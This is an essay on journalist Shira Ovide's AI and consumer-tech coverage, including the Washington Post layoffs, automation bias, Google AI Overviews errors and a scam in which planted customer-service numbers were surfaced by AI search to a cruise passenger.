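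Counts of the losses vary, partly because they measure different things. OPB's *Bezos cuts one-third of Washington Post workforce* (2026) gave a company-wide figure, and the Post declined to confirm basic data about its newsroom. Twelve days after the announcement, CJR's *The Washington Post Gave Up on Diverse Coverage Well Before Layoffs* (2026) put the loss at nearly half the newsroom, more than the third that the Post had first acknowledged. The Post had already lost more than 400 people in the previous three years, according to Washingtonian's *The Washington Post Laid Off One Third of Its Staff* (2026).

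The technology desk lost 14 people. The larger group it belonged to, which covered technology, science, health and business, shrank from 80 people to 33, according to a count by Post technology reporter Drew Harwell cited in TechCrunch's *The Washington Post is retreating from Silicon Valley when it matters most*. That cut of almost 60 percent was deeper than even the higher estimate for the newsroom. Those affected included reporters who covered artificial intelligence, internet culture and Amazon, which the Post's owner, Jeff Bezos, founded.

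Murray nevertheless told staff that technology would be a priority in the paper's new model. Washingtonian observed that this apparently did not extend to Caroline O'Donovan, who had covered Amazon. The promise is hard to take at face value, because Harwell's figures suggest that the group containing the technology desk did worse than the newsroom as a whole. Cuts to technology reporting would have been easier to reconcile with the promise if other subjects had lost even more reporters.

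The layoffs included most of the people who were to write The Tech Friend with Ovide. Fowler had been the Post's technology columnist since October 2017, after 16 years at The Wall Street Journal, and started his own Substack newsletter (Roush, 2026, *Washington Post tech columnist Fowler among the layoffs*). The Post also laid off Heather Kelly, who covered technology in everyday life, "from family to finances" (Roush, 2026, *Tech reporter Kelly among Washington Post layoffs*).

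Tatum Hunter had covered consumer technology for four years before she began writing about the internet. She too planned a Substack newsletter, according to *Hunter, covering tech and the internet, departing Washington Post* (Roush, 2026). Danielle Abril, who covered technology at work, was the fourth to leave, according to *Tech at work reporter Abril departs Washington Post* (Roush, 2026). At least four of the five colleagues named at The Tech Friend's launch had therefore lost their jobs.

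It is unclear whether Ovide kept her job or whether The Tech Friend continues. The last confirmed date for her at the Post is October 2025. In July 2026 her Bluesky profile, as shown on the site Flashes, read "Writes about A.I. for the Washington Post". But it may have been out of date, because Fowler's profile on the same page still listed him as a Post columnist five months after the paper had laid him off.

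## How AI entered her coverage

Before ChatGPT, Ovide wrote about AI as another technology that people expected too much from. Her On Tech edition of 15 March 2021, *A.I. is not what you think* (Ovide, 2021), was mostly an interview with Cade Metz, a Times colleague who had written a book about AI. She told readers to "stop imagining computers that can do everything we can do but better".

Metz described the neural network, a mathematical system that finds patterns in data. By analyzing thousands of cat photos, a network can learn what a cat looks like. Researchers built the first neural networks in the 1950s, but for decades they had too little data and computing power to make them useful. That began to change around 2010, and by 2021 Alexa, driverless cars, chatbots and warehouse robots relied on them.

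Ovide remarked that people sometimes talk about AI "as if it's a magic potion", which was close to her motto that technology is not magic. Metz blamed the field's pioneers for the name "artificial intelligence", which led people to picture a computer that could do anything a person can. Both were describing AI hype, meaning claims about what AI does or will soon do that go beyond the evidence offered for them. Metz's example was the self-driving car, which could recognize its surroundings, in some ways better than people, but could not drive everywhere at all times or react well to surprises on the road.

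Most of the judgments in the interview are his. He expected machines to produce misinformation on a massive scale, and he worried about autonomous weapons. He was most scared by companies promoting algorithms as free of human flaws, when some of the systems had learned from material on the internet and picked up the biases of the people who wrote it.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, eight days after The Tech Friend began. ChatGPT is generative AI, software that produces text, images or other material on request. Chatbots have existed for about 60 years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026), but recent ones adapt better and take more account of context. For a newsletter of practical advice, the important change was that readers could now use such a system themselves and had to decide when to believe it.

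### Mental health care

In February 2023 Ovide made a case for simple, targeted AI in mental health care. Such tools are easier to check. For example, if a program only flags urgent messages for a clinic, the staff can count how many it misses. An open-ended conversation with someone in distress is much harder to score.

The case for something more ambitious starts with the shortage of care. More than half of US counties lack psychiatric services, and providers meet only 27.2 percent of the country's estimated mental health needs, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*. Many people who confide in a chatbot would otherwise have nobody to talk to, so comparing the chatbot with a good therapist sets too high a standard in their case.

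Many Americans did not wait for targeted tools. Newsday reported that a poll by Elon University and The Washington Post found that 27 percent take personal, emotional or social queries to general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. That broad category includes entertainment and romantic chats as well as relationship advice, and the figure measures use, not benefit. Still, it shows that Ovide's preference for targeted tools was a poor guide to what people would do. A columnist who wanted to help them would soon have had to offer advice about general chatbots too.

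### Glue on pizza and the habit of trust

In 2024 Google widely released AI Overviews, AI-generated answers that appear above the usual links. One included the claim that glue could help cheese stick to pizza. Ovide wrote about it that May in a Post article, *Why Google's AI might recommend you mix glue into your pizza*. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, contributed the advice to "distrust and verify" (Willison, 2024).

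The pizza answer was funny and fairly harmless because most people know not to eat glue, but common sense is less help in spotting a wrong phone number. In AARP's *Your Guide to the New Google Search Results*, Mitchell, a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, says her husband began getting voicemails about erratic drivers, apparently meant for the police in Salem. His number was nowhere else on the internet, so she concluded that Google's AI had made up a number for the police line that happened to be his.

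Ovide (2025) discussed automation bias in *We trust AI chatbots too much. Here's how to fight it*, published on 3 June 2025. Automation bias is the tendency to trust information from a machine even when it contradicts what a person already knows. One of her examples predated chatbots. Faulty location data had pointed to a farm in Kansas, and people went there to confront residents who had done nothing wrong. Another example was lawyers who submitted unverified AI output to courts and risked fines or the loss of their licenses.

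She again drew on Willison's advice that people should not trust what a chatbot tells them until they have verified it. AI companies give similar warnings, and ChatGPT carries a notice that it can make mistakes. But people tend to ignore such notices when the answer sounds authoritative. Workers who fear for their jobs and feel pressure to produce more with AI have another reason not to check.

Breakthrough Journal's *When the Machine Is Usually Right* argues that automation bias is "somewhat bounded" among experts, who still have the skills to notice an error, while many everyday users lack that protection and judge an answer by how well it reads. This is plausible for a patient reading about an unfamiliar drug, but any lawyer knows how to look up a case, and some still did not do it. Because expertise helps only when people use it, Ovide was right to address her warning to professionals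 as well.

Her advice has a practical limit because checking takes time. Looking up a phone number on a company's website takes a minute, but checking a summary of a 200-page report may mean reading the report, in which case the summary saves no time. Most people will check only some answers, so they need to know which mistakes would have serious consequences, as the one in Ovide's next major example did.

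### The cruise line's phone number

She was writing about false customer service numbers before Google's AI was showing them. On 20 August 2024, in *Don’t trust Google for customer service numbers. It might be a scam* (Ovide, 2024), she reported finding apparent impostors of Delta Air Lines and the cryptocurrency company Coinbase high in ordinary Google results. They were still there 24 hours after she told Google about them. The correct numbers appeared at the very top, and she acknowledged that Google gets such numbers right most of the time, but Google would not say how often people were cheated. Fortune had recently reported that one man lost $100,000 after calling a false Coinbase number.

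The column's main evidence was an experiment by Mike Blumenthal, an analyst at the research firm Near Media. He and his collaborators tried to change the phone number on a business listing he controlled, "Illusory Laptop Repair". They succeeded on the third attempt, and the whole process took about 22 minutes. Google notified one person connected with the business, but not Blumenthal, who owned the account. The experiment involved only one listing, for an obscure business, and the people attacking it knew Google well. The result was alarming for a local repair shop, but an airline's listing may be much harder to alter, because Google said it weighs several signals before accepting a change, including the record of the users who suggest it.

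A year later, the same fraud had reached AI answers. The Washington Post published *Google’s AI pointed him to a customer service number* in mid-August 2025. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, reprints the column without a byline. The column is very probably Ovide's, since it continues her 2024 investigation in the same first-person style and with the same expert.

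Alex Rivlin, who runs a real estate company in Las Vegas, needed a shuttle to a cruise ship in Venice. He searched Google for Royal Caribbean's customer service number and called one that he said AI Overviews had highlighted. The person who answered knew the shuttle's price and pickup points, answered his questions about fees persuasively, and offered to waive some of them. Rivlin agreed to pay $768. The next day he found two bogus charges on his credit card, canceled the card, and had the charges reversed.

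Ovide and Blumenthal then searched for the number. Both Google and ChatGPT identified it as customer service for other cruise lines, including Disney and Princess. The method is simple:

- Scammers post a number they control on review sites, message boards and other pages, and claim that it belongs to a well-known company.
- Google's software looks for clues that information is relevant and credible, and one of those clues is how often it appears.
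- AI Overviews and ChatGPT may rely on similar clues, so they can repeat the number as an answer.

Blumenthal said fooling the new systems with such old techniques was "like shooting sitting ducks". Google replied that its results are effective for common searches, that it was working on rarer ones and that it had "taken action" on several of the examples. OpenAI said that many of the pages ChatGPT had cited seemed to be gone, and that the chatbot's information could take time to catch up. The column disclosed that the Post had a content partnership with OpenAI.

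Rivlin mostly blamed the criminals and himself. Ovide wrote that she largely blamed Google, because she had seen so many versions of the trick. That seems fair, since Google had known about false numbers for years before it began presenting some of them in what look like considered answers.

She advised readers to be suspicious of phone numbers in search results or chatbots and to look at the linked pages before calling. Checking the linked pages is a weaker safeguard than the one she recommended in 2024, which was to look for the same number on the business's own website, app or social media accounts, because scammers may have written the linked pages. Tom's Guide's *I almost got scammed by AI Overviews* is stricter, advising readers never to call a number straight from an AI Overview and to get it from the company's official site instead. But an official number can be hard to find. Rivlin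 had looked in Royal Caribbean's app and found no number, though the company says it shows one there, on its websites and on its invoices.

In the column, Lily Ray, a search specialist at the marketing firm Amsive, wanted Google to stop showing AI Overviews when people search for business numbers. This would be easy to do, and users would lose little. She and Blumenthal also thought Google should take such numbers only from its databases of vetted business information, but that depends on how good the vetting is. The year before, Blumenthal had slipped a false number into Google's database of business listings, which may be one of the databases they meant.

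Other organizations soon recorded the case, with small distortions. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1187* describes Rivlin as "incurring $768 in fraudulent charges", but $768 was the price he agreed to on the phone, and the column gives no amount for the bogus charges. The OECD's *Google AI Overviews Reduce Publisher Traffic and Enable Fraud* (2025) describes "users being defrauded" after scammers exploited both Google's and OpenAI's systems. The column names one victim, who used Google, and shows only that ChatGPT repeated the phone number. The OECD's entry is labeled "AI generated" and may draw on other reports as well.

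Tom's Guide reports that banks and credit unions are warning customers about phone numbers in AI search results, which suggests that Rivlin's case was not isolated. But nobody has published a good estimate of how common the fraud is.

In 2025 Ovide also commented on facial recognition in Amazon's Ring doorbells and on apparently AI-generated imitation books for sale on Amazon. Careful checking helps less in these cases. A visitor whose face a doorbell scans did not choose the product and cannot change its settings. A shopper can look up an author before buying, but an author whose book has been imitated depends on Amazon to remove the copy.

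### How her judgments have held up

In these columns Ovide saw a use for AI in narrow jobs but doubted that a fluent answer deserved belief, and she was neither for nor against AI in general. She asked readers to verify what AI told them, and companies to stop leaving so much of that work to readers. In 2024 she complained that Google "makes you largely responsible for dodging the criminals". She asked less of lawmakers on AI than on privacy, where she urged readers to support state laws. Catastrophic risk and alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as intended, hardly come up, apart from Metz's remark about autonomous weapons.

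The 2021 edition is the most dated. In it, Ovide introduced AI as "currently less capable than people", which was true at the time but is no longer true of much intellectual work. In her 2025 column on chatbots, she also cautioned readers that generative AI has no true intelligence. However "true" is defined, the phrase gives a poor idea of what the systems can now do. Her warning that they can make things up was more useful.

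The advice to distrust and verify has held up better. Ovide published it in May 2024 in response to an answer that hardly anyone would have acted on. Fifteen months later Rivlin, by his account, acted on an ordinary-looking AI answer that led him to a scammer. The advice does not depend on how capable the models are, because a mistake in an ordinary-looking answer is hard to spot no matter how often the model makes one.

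A critic could fairly object that a consumer columnist sees AI at its worst, because she hears from people whom a product has failed, often a free one that has to answer in a second or two. Someone who knew AI only from failures such as glue on pizza and false phone numbers would have been badly unprepared for 2026. That June, Willison (2026) quoted the software engineer Charity Majors, who wrote that AI enthusiasts "are not wrong" and that "real, non-imaginary, discontinuous leaps in capabilities" were starting to appear. Ovide's columns gave readers little reason to expect this.

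In her defense, products can fail their users even as the underlying models improve. Rivlin ran into trouble because scammers had planted false information where Google would find it, and Google chose to display it as an answer. A more capable model would still need a reliable source for a phone number. Better models may even make people less careful, since someone who has found a chatbot right 99 times has little reason to check the hundredth answer.

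This defense is limited because ability and reliability are partly linked. The number that fooled Rivlin supposedly belonged to several competing cruise lines. A careful researcher would have found that odd, and a more capable system with time to search might detect the problem too. Such improvements could make some of Ovide's advice obsolete, but only if Google builds them into the free search page Rivlin used. Until then, readers are better off getting a company's number from its own website.
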